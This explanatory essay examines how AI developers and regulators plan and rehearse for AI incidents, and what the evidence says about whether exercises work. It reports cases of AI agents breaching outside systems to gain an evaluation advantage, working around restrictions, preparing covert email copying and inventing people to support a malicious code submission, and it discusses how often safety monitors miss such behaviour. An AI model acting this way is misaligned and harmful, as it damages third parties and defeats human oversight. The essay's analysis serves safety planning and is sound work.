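Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to write internal emergency procedures and run exercises on them. Its examples were a pause in training after a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that might force the company to restrict access to a released model. The changelog records no change to this clause in either 2025 revision, so the promise probably dates from October 2024 or earlier.

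None of these examples involves an AI system exceeding its limits without an outside attacker, which is what happened in 2026. Anthropic did not present the list as complete, so it may have practised for that too.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 still provides for a responsible officer, anonymous reporting by staff and a yearly outside review, but it no longer includes the clause on exercises. The changelog calls this version a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention the deletion. Version 3.4, published in July 2026, does not restore the clause.

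Outsiders paid more attention to a bigger change, the loss of Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they disliked the new version at first but came to view it more positively, mainly because Anthropic will now publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. They do not discuss the exercises.

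Without the pause commitment, Anthropic had less reason to rehearse a pause. The other two examples matter as much as before, since Anthropic still promises to protect its weights and guard against jailbreaks. The company may well still hold exercises on them, but the outside reviewer checks only whether Anthropic has kept the policy's main procedural commitments, which no longer include an exercise.

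Anthropic may also have moved the subject to a separate framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the framework describes how the company would respond to a safety incident. Staff may or may not have practised that response.

Red-teaming has kept a firmer place in the policy. Version 3.4 sets a goal for Anthropic's own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. An observer could check whether the company has met this goal, but the goal concerns the model's safeguards, not the people who would have to respond when those safeguards fail.

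The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published as a draft in December 2023, said an internal safety group would call for "safety drills" and recommended at least one a year. The drills were meant to help staff practise default responses to fast-moving emergencies. The revised framework of April 2025 has no equivalent clause.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had formal incident-response plans with specific protocols for AI safety incidents. It said these included escalation thresholds, named response leads and on-call staff in several departments, and that it had worked lessons from experience into the plans.

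The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. In its Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, however, the company says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. Because this clause depends on a model's capabilities, it would not obviously apply if an agent with ordinary abilities got into a hospital's records without authorization.

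### What the rules require

Recent rules on advanced AI mostly require companies to write plans and report incidents. They say little about practising.

| Rule | Status | Plan for incidents | Exercise | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | Procedures for identifying and reporting serious incidents | No crisis exercise, though the security measures include red-teaming | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
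| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers the response to critical incidents | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A published safety framework | No | 72 hours |
| White House model review | Voluntary | No | No | None |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would formalise what many leading developers already did. That is probably true of publishing a framework. A duty to hold an exercise would have gone further, because a company couldn't meet it with a document alone.

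California does not require AI developers to test their plans for losing control of a model, but other industries already have such a duty. Hurley notes in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that the security standard for payment cards and the American health-privacy law HIPAA both require organisations to test their incident-response plans regularly. Under HIPAA, for example, a clinic has to test its plan for a leak of patient records.

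A legal duty to hold exercises would not make them useful. One security researcher told Hurley that many organisations hold a tabletop because they have heard it is a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with nothing measurable to show for it. A law that required only an annual exercise could easily lead to more exercises like that. It would work better if it also required a measured result, such as the time needed to stop every copy of an agent, and a deadline for fixing whatever went wrong.

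The White House review gives the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), so officials may find a dangerous ability before the public can use it. But the review is tied to a model's release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. Federal plans for responding to an incident, including the two CISA tabletops, have mostly covered cybersecurity and information sharing.

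Government auditors have also run a red-team test. In results reported in November, GAO investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the products' safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

### Rehearsing the political aftermath

In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut people off from banks, the internet or even power and water.

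The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and then move quickly to shut AI down. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, Congress might lack the expertise, and anyone can already download capable open-weight models. The planning included red-teaming worst cases but focused on educating members of Congress. The executives did not expect regulation to pass soon and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe.

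OpenAI replied that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". This suggests that OpenAI still practises for emergencies even though its framework no longer requires drills. OpenAI did not say what the teams practise or whether anything changes afterwards. Anthropic declined to comment.

Many of Curi's industry sources expected a major event within six to 12 months. They know the systems well, but they are unnamed and nobody has a record of their past forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some people in the security industry are more sceptical. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately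 Gaming Out What Happens*.

Companies have good reason to prepare for the politics of a blackout, because a government may give orders within hours and will need someone who can explain what those orders would do. But a plan that is mainly about what to tell Congress does nothing to shorten the outage. It also assumes a particular kind of attack under a particular Congress.

The more general case is a government ordering a company to switch off a model immediately, for whatever reason. The company could practise this with its lawyers, engineers and largest customers. They would find out who is allowed to accept such an order, which hospitals and banks need a warning first, and whether the company can prove it complied.

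### What the Hugging Face attack tested

In the summer of 2026, several incidents tested how quickly organisations could detect, stop and report AI agents that had gone outside their limits.

| Incident | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, 19 July | 8 days |
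| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | Notice to the government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Misconfigured evaluations of Anthropic's models | Earliest evaluation, April | Anthropic discloses the breaches, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute's evaluation | Institute detects unusual data transfers, 28 July | It stops the runs and isolates the machines | Less than an hour |

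The intervals start and stop at different events, so the table does not rank the organisations. For example, the institute's hour is counted from when somebody noticed a problem, while the 84 days are counted from when the access took place.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation compromised Hugging Face's production systems while looking for an advantage. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the actions were unintended and resulted from the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. The earlier fictional exercise involved 14 copies of one agent, while METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the real attack.

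Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious on its own systems. In the invented exercise, the university phoned the company first, but Hugging Face did not know whom to phone. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's response leads and on-call staff could not help until somebody called them. The company had described these arrangements eight months earlier, and they may have worked well from 19 July onwards. A tabletop exercise that opens with an alarm would have missed the problem, because its first inject gives players the information that OpenAI lacked for eight days. A covert red-team exercise would have had a better chance of finding it.

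The attack also seems to have affected the systems OpenAI would have used to respond. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a public event in November that the agents had returned from Hugging Face and taken control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. This is an outsider's summary, but if it is right, the players in an AI developer's next exercise should have to manage without some of their own computers.

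### OpenAI's new alarm

OpenAI has since rebuilt its response system. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants to eventually make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

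The best feature of this design is that staff pause the agent when they are uncertain, without first having to prove what it is doing or why. This rule makes pausing a no-regret action and avoids some of the delay of waiting for an executive.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days earlier than the actual detection. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this attack, so this result is a poor guide to how the system would perform on the next one. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers have not seen.

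An early alarm also helps only if staff believe it. Suppose the monitor raises 20 alarms a day and one in a thousand is real. Somebody who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and would make a mistake, on average, once every 50 days. OpenAI could measure how often staff dismiss credible alarms by occasionally planting realistic ones without telling the people on shift, then counting how many they dismiss.

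Anthropic has published figures on its own monitoring for sabotage. It ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks that it had specially designed. The monitor never caught 20 of them, and it caught only eight every time. It therefore caught the other 12 between one and nine times out of ten. These figures imply that a single run would on average catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks:

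(8 + 12 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.23 and (8 + 12 × 0.9) / 40 = 0.47.

Axios also gives a headline figure of 50% for malicious behaviour caught, which matches the share of attacks that the monitor caught at least once in ten attempts. Staff may not get ten attempts in a real incident. The simulated attacks may be harder to spot than most real misbehaviour, though a capable system evading detection would presumably use attacks that are hard to spot. METR later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

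Stopping the agents is a separate problem, because a large AI system runs on many computers and can't be shut off by unplugging one machine. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can block one request, one agent or a whole company account, and cancels the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer could test that claim in a drill before relying on it.

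Finding the cause may take much longer than any of these steps. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had prepared a way to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised person, but had never used it. OpenAI had all the agent's records and several weeks to study them, and still said it was uncertain of the cause. It thought the behaviour might be a side effect of training meant to make models resist manipulation. Night-shift staff with 30 minutes are unlikely to do better.

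### Eighty-four days and the reporting clock

On 18 June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice on 10 September.

The 84 days have two parts:

time from access to notice = time to discover + time to report.

The correction needed depends on when the developer discovered the access. If discovery took 80 days, the developer's monitoring was bad, but it reported promptly. If discovery took four days, its monitoring was reasonably good, but somebody then kept quiet for 80 days.

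Reporting laws address only the second part. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that never looks for incidents won't miss the deadline. The developer must report to California's emergency agency but does not have to tell the organisation whose systems an agent entered.

Many incidents like this one would probably not count under SB 53 anyway. The law covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads files it should not, without hurting anybody, does not meet the first standard and might not meet the second. These limits make some sense, because a state agency that received a report of every odd action would soon stop reading them. But companies could use small incidents for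 practice, and those incidents are the only evidence of how quickly a developer would notice a large one.

Anthropic disclosed more such cases on 9 October. Its models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data they were not supposed to have. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, reports the company's view that the cases had minimal effects on the outside world. Several occurred in ordinary use rather than in tests.

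Developers could make such disclosures more useful by always giving the same times: when the agent first exceeded its limits, when an alarm went off, when a person understood the alarm, when the agent stopped and when the affected organisation heard about the incident. Outsiders could then compare incidents with one another and with exercise results. At present it is hard to tell whether a company has improved.

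### When the test becomes the incident

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but the outside test environments were misconfigured and gave them internet access.

People have confused exercises with real events before. On 9 November 1979, a recording of a simulated missile attack was transmitted beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American fighter aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to a diplomatic account from the time cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. Commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons.

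In the 2026 evaluations, agents attacked real companies during an exercise. This mistake is harder for organisers to notice than the one in 1979, when people responded to an exercise as if it were an attack, because organisers expect to see successful attacks. A logged break-in will look like a good result unless they check who owns the server.

An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that such events may be fairly common under some conditions. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support its request, but the project's human maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The institute found no resulting harm.

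With only 122 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 4% to 15%, and the conditions were far from normal use. But evaluators often want such conditions, because they are trying to find out what a model can do without its safeguards. If each run independently has an 8.2% chance of an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one is

1 − (112/122)^10 ≈ 57% in ten runs, and 1 − (112/122)^50 ≈ 99% in fifty.

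An evaluator who plans 50 runs like these should therefore expect an unsanctioned action and have somebody on duty to stop it. The institute stopped one within an hour of noticing the data transfers. In the software project, the last safeguard was a volunteer who had not agreed to take part and probably did not know there was a test.

Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations after the breaches. It has since resumed them with new security requirements for the evaluators, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a blog post by the compliance firm Captain Compliance. The post says the new approach uses several layers of control so that safety does not depend only on the model's guardrails.

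The rules for red-team exercises at banks already limit testers to agreed systems and let a control team halt the test. An AI agent must be told which systems it may access and also technically blocked from the rest, because a misconfigured network can let it reach anything. Credentials made for a test should stop working when the test ends.

Evaluators can also test the barrier before they test the model. They could put a harmless computer of their own outside the permitted area and see whether a simple program inside can contact it. If it can, they have found the fault without involving another company. They could then order the program to stop and check the network's records an hour later, since the control panel may show that the program has stopped while a second process is still running.

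## What the evidence says about whether exercises work

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer publicly promise to hold emergency exercises. How much that matters depends on what exercises achieve. There is good evidence that exercises make participants feel better prepared and some evidence that participants learn from them. Hardly anyone has measured whether exercises improve the response to a real disaster.

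### What participants learn

There is little research on whether exercises work, and much of it comes from health care. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* describes a search for evaluations of health exercises that returned 5,578 results, of which ten were relevant. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* reviews 15 articles, ten of which evaluate a single exercise. Studies of a single exercise usually have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of anything else the participants did around that time.

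Training specialists often use the Kirkpatrick model to evaluate whether people liked the training, learned anything and then behaved differently, and whether results improved. Most evidence on exercises concerns liking and learning. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses*, ran a four-and-a-half-hour tabletop competition for 90 Chinese nurses. Their measures included a questionnaire on satisfaction and self-confidence.

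Exercises can raise participants' confidence without a clear gain in knowledge. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 trainee doctors took part in a tabletop exercise. Average scores on a test of medical knowledge were 63% before and 64% afterwards, while self-rated confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. All 13 people who answered the second survey called the exercise an effective way to learn. That is too few responses to rule out a modest gain in knowledge, and at least four of the 22 people who answered the first survey never took part in the exercise.

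Studies with comparison groups are more encouraging. *Training Nurses for Disasters*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 40 nursing students prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either a simulation or an ordinary workshop. Both groups improved, but the simulation group remembered more and had better practical skills. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* reports that lectures improved preparedness more when teachers combined them with tabletop exercises. Practice therefore probably teaches people something, although a classroom test is very different from working in a hospital during a disaster.

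Evidence from real emergencies consists largely of participants' opinions. According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had exercised together said this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. They may be right, but they could not compare it with how they would have responded without the exercises. The evidence for Cyber Storm and GridEx has much the same weakness.

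A survey taken at the end of an afternoon exercise can't show whether greater confidence will help a junior engineer raise the alarm at night or stop the engineer from checking the playbook.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Participants rated the international health exercises lowest on identifying key gaps. But finding a gap may be easier than fixing it, as officials in Louisiana discovered.

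In July 2004, more than 300 people spent eight days in workshops about Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that floods New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes what happened between the exercise and the hurricane.

State officials first asked FEMA for money in 2000 but didn't get enough for the exercise until 2004, and then had about six weeks to design it. They therefore used the exercise to write the plan, although exercises usually test a plan that already exists. To save money, they also left evacuation before the storm out of the exercise, since other plans already covered it.

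| Problem | What planners had done before Katrina | What happened in Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuing people from the flood | Agreed to take them to high ground and then to temporary medical sites | Crews rescued thousands, but left many on dry ground for days without food or water |
| Moving survivors out of the city | Drawn up a timetable that needed 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall | No level of government had arranged the buses |
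| Evacuating hospitals that lost power | Foreseen the problem but found no solution | An official email on the morning of landfall said that nobody had finished this part of the plan |
| Evacuating residents before the storm | Left it out of the exercise | Many people stayed, and some of their deaths were preventable |

The exercise was only partly responsible for finding these gaps, because a FEMA study had already reported in 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. The workshops added practical detail. In July 2005 the city's emergency chief said he had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. Participants judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete, and the storm arrived a month later.

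A follow-up session planned for September 2004 might have exposed the shortage of drivers much earlier. Officials postponed it because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what the agency eventually committed to the project. About a day before landfall, FEMA's night shift read the draft plan and found federal tasks that nobody had addressed.

The head of the company that ran the workshops told the Senate that the unfinished plan had saved lives. She had an interest in saying so, but rescuers did use the plan's system of high ground and medical sites, which partly supports her claim. Senate investigators thought the response would have been far better if officials had completed the work earlier.

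Pam's designers predicted 67,000 deaths, but Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. The error did little to reduce the exercise's value for finding gaps, because a city that needs 600 buses and has no drivers for them has a serious problem at either death toll.

### Forecasting what people will decide

In the late 1990s the executives of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, wanted to know how rivals would behave in a new market. They role-played the rivals' managers, but the result was so different from what they believed that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later said the role-play had been right.

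Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and then tests the method properly. He used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike and a pay dispute in American football. Each conflict came with a list of possible decisions. Some people chose the decision they thought most likely, and game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, used whatever analysis they liked. In the role-plays, each person read a role and a description of the conflict. The group then acted out the dispute, usually for up to about an hour, and recorded its decision.

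Choosing at random from the lists would have been right 27% of the time on average. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts.

| Method | Correct in six conflicts | Correct in eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement, mostly by students | 28% | 32% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Role-play, mostly by students | 64% | 62% |

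In the nurses' dispute, 18 of 22 groups reached the same settlement as the real parties. The students were not experts on hospitals or pay, so their accuracy probably came from having to respond to one another.

One weakness of the comparison with game theorists is that only 21 of the 558 Green contacted took part. Most of those who gave a reason for refusing said they were busy, but ten objected that the problems did not suit game theory or lacked the necessary information. Green addressed this objection in his follow-up by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, but the theorists still did no better than students using their own judgement.

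The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argues in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the design favoured the game theorists. He was not neutral, since the role-play results for four of the six conflicts came from his own earlier experiments.

A more serious limit is the small number of conflicts. Hundreds of people took part, but they forecast only six outcomes, and role-play did best in five. If role-play were equally likely to win or lose each comparison, it would win at least five about 11% of the time. This calculation ignores the size of the differences, so it somewhat understates the evidence for role-play. The eight-conflict study adds some evidence, although five of its conflicts came from earlier research.

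Green's results suggest that Bloomfield's "ultimate temerity" is too harsh when applied to a single decision in a dispute between a few parties, but they do not show that an exercise can forecast a whole crisis. If each of five successive decisions has a 62% chance of matching reality, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is only 9%. Forecasters in a real crisis also aren't given a short list of possible outcomes that includes the correct one.

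Comparing a conflict systematically with similar past cases is cheaper than running an exercise and provides part of the benefit. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's doctoral thesis, people who used this method forecast decisions correctly 45% of the time.

### When the organisers rescue the plan

Any of these benefits can disappear if the organisers prevent the exercise from exposing flaws in the plan. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, which involved 13,500 US military personnel and cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the exercise's purpose as assessing a way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing Red force. According to the National Security Archive (2024), his force used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat the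 simulated American fleet in ten minutes.

The control team then changed the result. According to Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had judged that the American side, called Blue, lost major warships and amphibious ships. The control team ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, all of other types. Van Riper writes that the team had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

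From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's staff. Red units had to switch on their air-defence radars and absorb Blue's attacks. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the control team scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue's sensors could not find the Red commander, so the organisers gave Blue his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

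General Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, defended these limits at a press briefing, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that the enemy could think freely but could not be unconstrained, because the exercise used real troops and equipment that were available only for a short time. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended restarting. He said that if he died on the first day, he could spend the next 13 doing nothing, or the organisers could revive him and get 13 more days of experiment, a remark reproduced in Tabletap's *Millennium Challenge*.

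Pace was right about the restart, because sending thousands of assembled people home after ten minutes would have been wasteful. But his argument doesn't justify scripting the enemy's later moves and then treating Blue's success as evidence for the new way of fighting. Kernan did show some restraint by putting forward only two of the four main concepts as ready for approval.

Van Riper was an interested party who had lost control of his own force. He called his evaluations subjective and noted that a later check of the simulation reduced Blue's estimated losses by one ship. But the official account that Tabletap quotes also acknowledges that "the end state was scripted".

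If a plan is defeated during an exercise, the organiser can restart honestly by recording the defeat as a finding, telling everyone about the reset, and labelling every later result that the control team decided in advance. Training can continue after the restart, but the defeat still counts as a failure of the plan.

### Plans that reassure outsiders

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described how organisations sometimes write plans for disasters they have little idea how to control, such as an enormous oil spill or a nuclear war. He called these plans "fantasy documents" because they mainly persuade outsiders that somebody is in charge. Regulators and the public can rarely check such a plan, and an exercise can make it more convincing without making it more workable.

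After the Hurricane Pam workshops, officials announced that Louisiana was better prepared for a major hurricane, according to AlabamaWX's *On This Date in 2004* (2017). This may have been true in the narrow sense that they had met one another and started a plan, but residents without cars would not have learned from the announcement that nobody had arranged buses for them.

Still, an exercise is one of the few ways to expose a fantasy document. For example, participants in the follow-up workshop reported that transport planning was less than 10% complete. An organisation can reasonably reassure the public if it has passed a test it could have failed. Before an exercise, a regulator could ask the company to name a result that would make it tell customers it was not ready. If no result would, the exercise can't support a claim of readiness.

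### Reports that change nothing

An after-action report can be too mild to be useful, particularly if its writer works for the people who made the mistakes. Even an accurate report can have little effect. Exercise Cygnus exposed Britain's lack of capacity for a pandemic about three years before Covid. Van Riper's report remained classified until 2024, and officials took eleven years to answer the request that led to its release.

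In *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Donahue and Tuohy examined reports on major American disasters and spoke to experienced responders. They found the same problems repeatedly, including poor coordination between leaders and failed communications. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), Birkland applied Clarke's idea of fantasy documents to post-disaster reports. He argued that agencies often publish "lessons learned" soon after a disaster to show that they have acted, before anyone has had time to learn from it.

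Repeated findings are weaker evidence of forgetting than they seem, because fixed problems drop out of later reports. Suppose an exercise finds 20 faults and the organisation corrects 12. If the next exercise finds the other eight and nothing new, every item in the second report will be a repeat, and a reader might conclude that nobody had learned anything. Some faults also persist because they are expensive to fix or because no single organisation can fix them.

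Researchers can settle whether exercises work by tracking whether individual corrections are made. A recommendation to "improve evacuation planning" can recur in reports for decades, but someone can check within days whether the city has hired the drivers it needs for an evacuation.

### When participants learn the script

People who repeat an exercise may improve because they remember what happens next. For example, a team that knows the monitoring screens will go blank at 17:00 can print the phone list beforehand. Its better score is weak evidence that it would cope better if the screens failed without warning.

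This is not always a fault. Pilots and firefighters repeat set procedures so they can carry them out under stress, and a company may want its staff to save the logs without thinking about it. But it is a mistake to treat a faster time on a familiar scenario as evidence of readiness for an unfamiliar one.

Organisers can separate improved skill from familiarity with the scenario by running a second exercise in which half the teams repeat the old scenario and half get a new one of similar difficulty. Suppose teams took an average of 84 minutes to stop a runaway agent in the first exercise, and in the second they take 50 minutes on the old scenario and 75 on the new one. Teams repeating the old scenario were 34 minutes faster, but only nine minutes of that improvement carry over to a new situation. The other 25 probably come from knowing the script.

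### Why cheaper breaches prove little

Security vendors and insurers often say that companies that rehearse lose less money when attackers break in. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022*, for example, put the average cost of a breach at $3.26 million for organisations that had an incident-response team and tested their plan, and $5.92 million for those that did neither. These figures don't separate the effect of exercises from the effect of having a team.

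They are also only a correlation. Companies that hold exercises probably also have more security staff, newer software and better backups, any of which could make a breach cheaper. Suppose a breach costs $3 million at a well-run company and $6 million at a badly run one, and exercises make no difference at all. If there are equal numbers of each, and 80% of the well-run companies but only 20% of the others hold exercises, the average costs are

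- with exercises: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = $3.6 million
- without exercises: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = $5.4 million.

Exercises appear to save $1.8 million per breach in this example although they save nothing.

Differences in detection can also distort the comparison. A careful company may notice ten small break-ins that a careless one would miss, which lowers its average cost per breach but not its total losses. Exercises can also look less effective than they are if regulators make the riskiest firms hold them. An insurer can still reasonably charge less to companies that rehearse, because it only needs to know which customers are safer, but a company deciding whether to hold an exercise needs to know what effect the exercise would have.

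### A study that could measure the effect

*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that large emergencies are too rare for most studies to use as the outcome. Suppose an exercise cuts the chance of a badly failed response from 40% to 20%. Researchers would need about 160 serious incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. If 100 organisations each had a 5% chance of a serious incident in a given year, it would take more than 30 years to observe that many.

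Unannounced drills would be much quicker. The study could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit organisations and run a surprise drill at each. They record how long staff take to reach someone with authority, stop the affected system and warn outsiders.
2. They randomly assign half the organisations to a tabletop exercise. Staff at the others spend the same number of hours reading and discussing their plan, and get the exercise when the study ends.
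3. Six months later, they run another surprise drill at every organisation, with a different cause. People who do not know which organisations had the exercise score the results.
4. After a year, they check which corrections each organisation has actually made.

Random assignment deals with the selection problem because well-run companies are equally likely to be in either group. Without the extra hours with the plan, researchers could not tell whether the exercise helped or whether any afternoon spent on the plan would have done as much.

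The number of organisations depends on how much their times vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 minutes and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 15-minute improvement. The usual formula for the size of each group gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 15² ≈ 63.

The drill at the start reduces n, the number of organisations needed in each group, because it shows which ones were already fast. If the correlation between times in the two drills is 0.7, researchers can multiply n by 1 − 0.7², which leaves about 32 in each group. A regulator that supervises 64 similar firms could run this study.

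The same study could test how well exercises find gaps. Researchers could plant 20 known faults, such as a dead phone number or a missing legal power, in a copy of the playbook that nobody would use in a real emergency. They could then count how many faults the players find and how many an expert finds just by reading the document. If the expert finds 18 in an hour, the company should fix the faults that a reader can find before holding an exercise that takes an afternoon of its executives' time.

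The drill at the start would train both groups, so the study would measure only what a tabletop adds to a drill. Organisations that volunteer may also be more willing to learn than most. A faster response in a drill may not carry over to a real emergency, when people are frightened and the phones are down. Researchers could check this in part by asking every organisation to record the same times in its real incidents, including small ones, and seeing whether those that responded faster in the drills also did so in the incidents.

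## Where advanced AI strains the method

Surprise drills can show how quickly people respond, but that matters less if an AI agent can finish its work before anyone responds.

### Speed

The argument from speed is that an agent can do serious harm within minutes, while people need longer than that to notice a problem, discuss it and agree on what to do. If both claims are true, a tabletop exercise rehearses a response that will come too late.

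*BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes an automated system for cyber defence, reports that intruders now take 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they enter to a second. The fastest took 27 seconds. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) concludes that no process that requires a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act can work in 27 seconds.

Suppose an intruder takes an average of 29 minutes to move to a second computer and is equally likely to move in any given minute. A team that needs 84 minutes to stop an agent, as in the invented exercise, would then stop only about 6% of intruders before they moved. The share would be 36% for a team that needs 30 minutes and 98% for an automatic stop that takes 27 seconds.

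But reaching a second computer is not a catastrophe. Although the Hugging Face attack consisted of thousands of very fast actions, it lasted three days. OpenAI lost time because it took eight days to notice the attack, not because discussion was slow. So far, then, the first premise is stronger for single steps than for whole incidents.

Where seconds do matter, people can decide in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that an accountable person allows a machine to take without further approval. Each action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Other actions need approval, or the machine can't take them at all. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) similarly recommends quick automatic reactions in each part of a network, alongside a central security team that makes slower decisions.

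A tabletop is a good way to draw up such an envelope. Players can go through a list of proposed automatic stops and say what each would interrupt. They might let a program suspend one agent's login but not disconnect a hospital. They may also find that nobody at the table can approve the list. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a survey in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, typically the chief information officer, who often could not halt a deployment.

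Only a live test shows whether a stop order works on an AI agent and on any other agents to which it has delegated work. An opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes that defence programmes demonstrate under stress that the order reaches all of these agents, that independent records confirm this, and that people can carry on without the AI.

The highest-stakes decisions, such as those about the largest shutdowns, are likely to stay slow. Gruetzemacher thinks measures against a hostile system need national-security-level authorisation. Hardly anyone would let a program cut off a city's electricity, because restoring power would not undo the harm to a patient on a ventilator. An intruder could also trigger an automatic shutdown to cause an outage.

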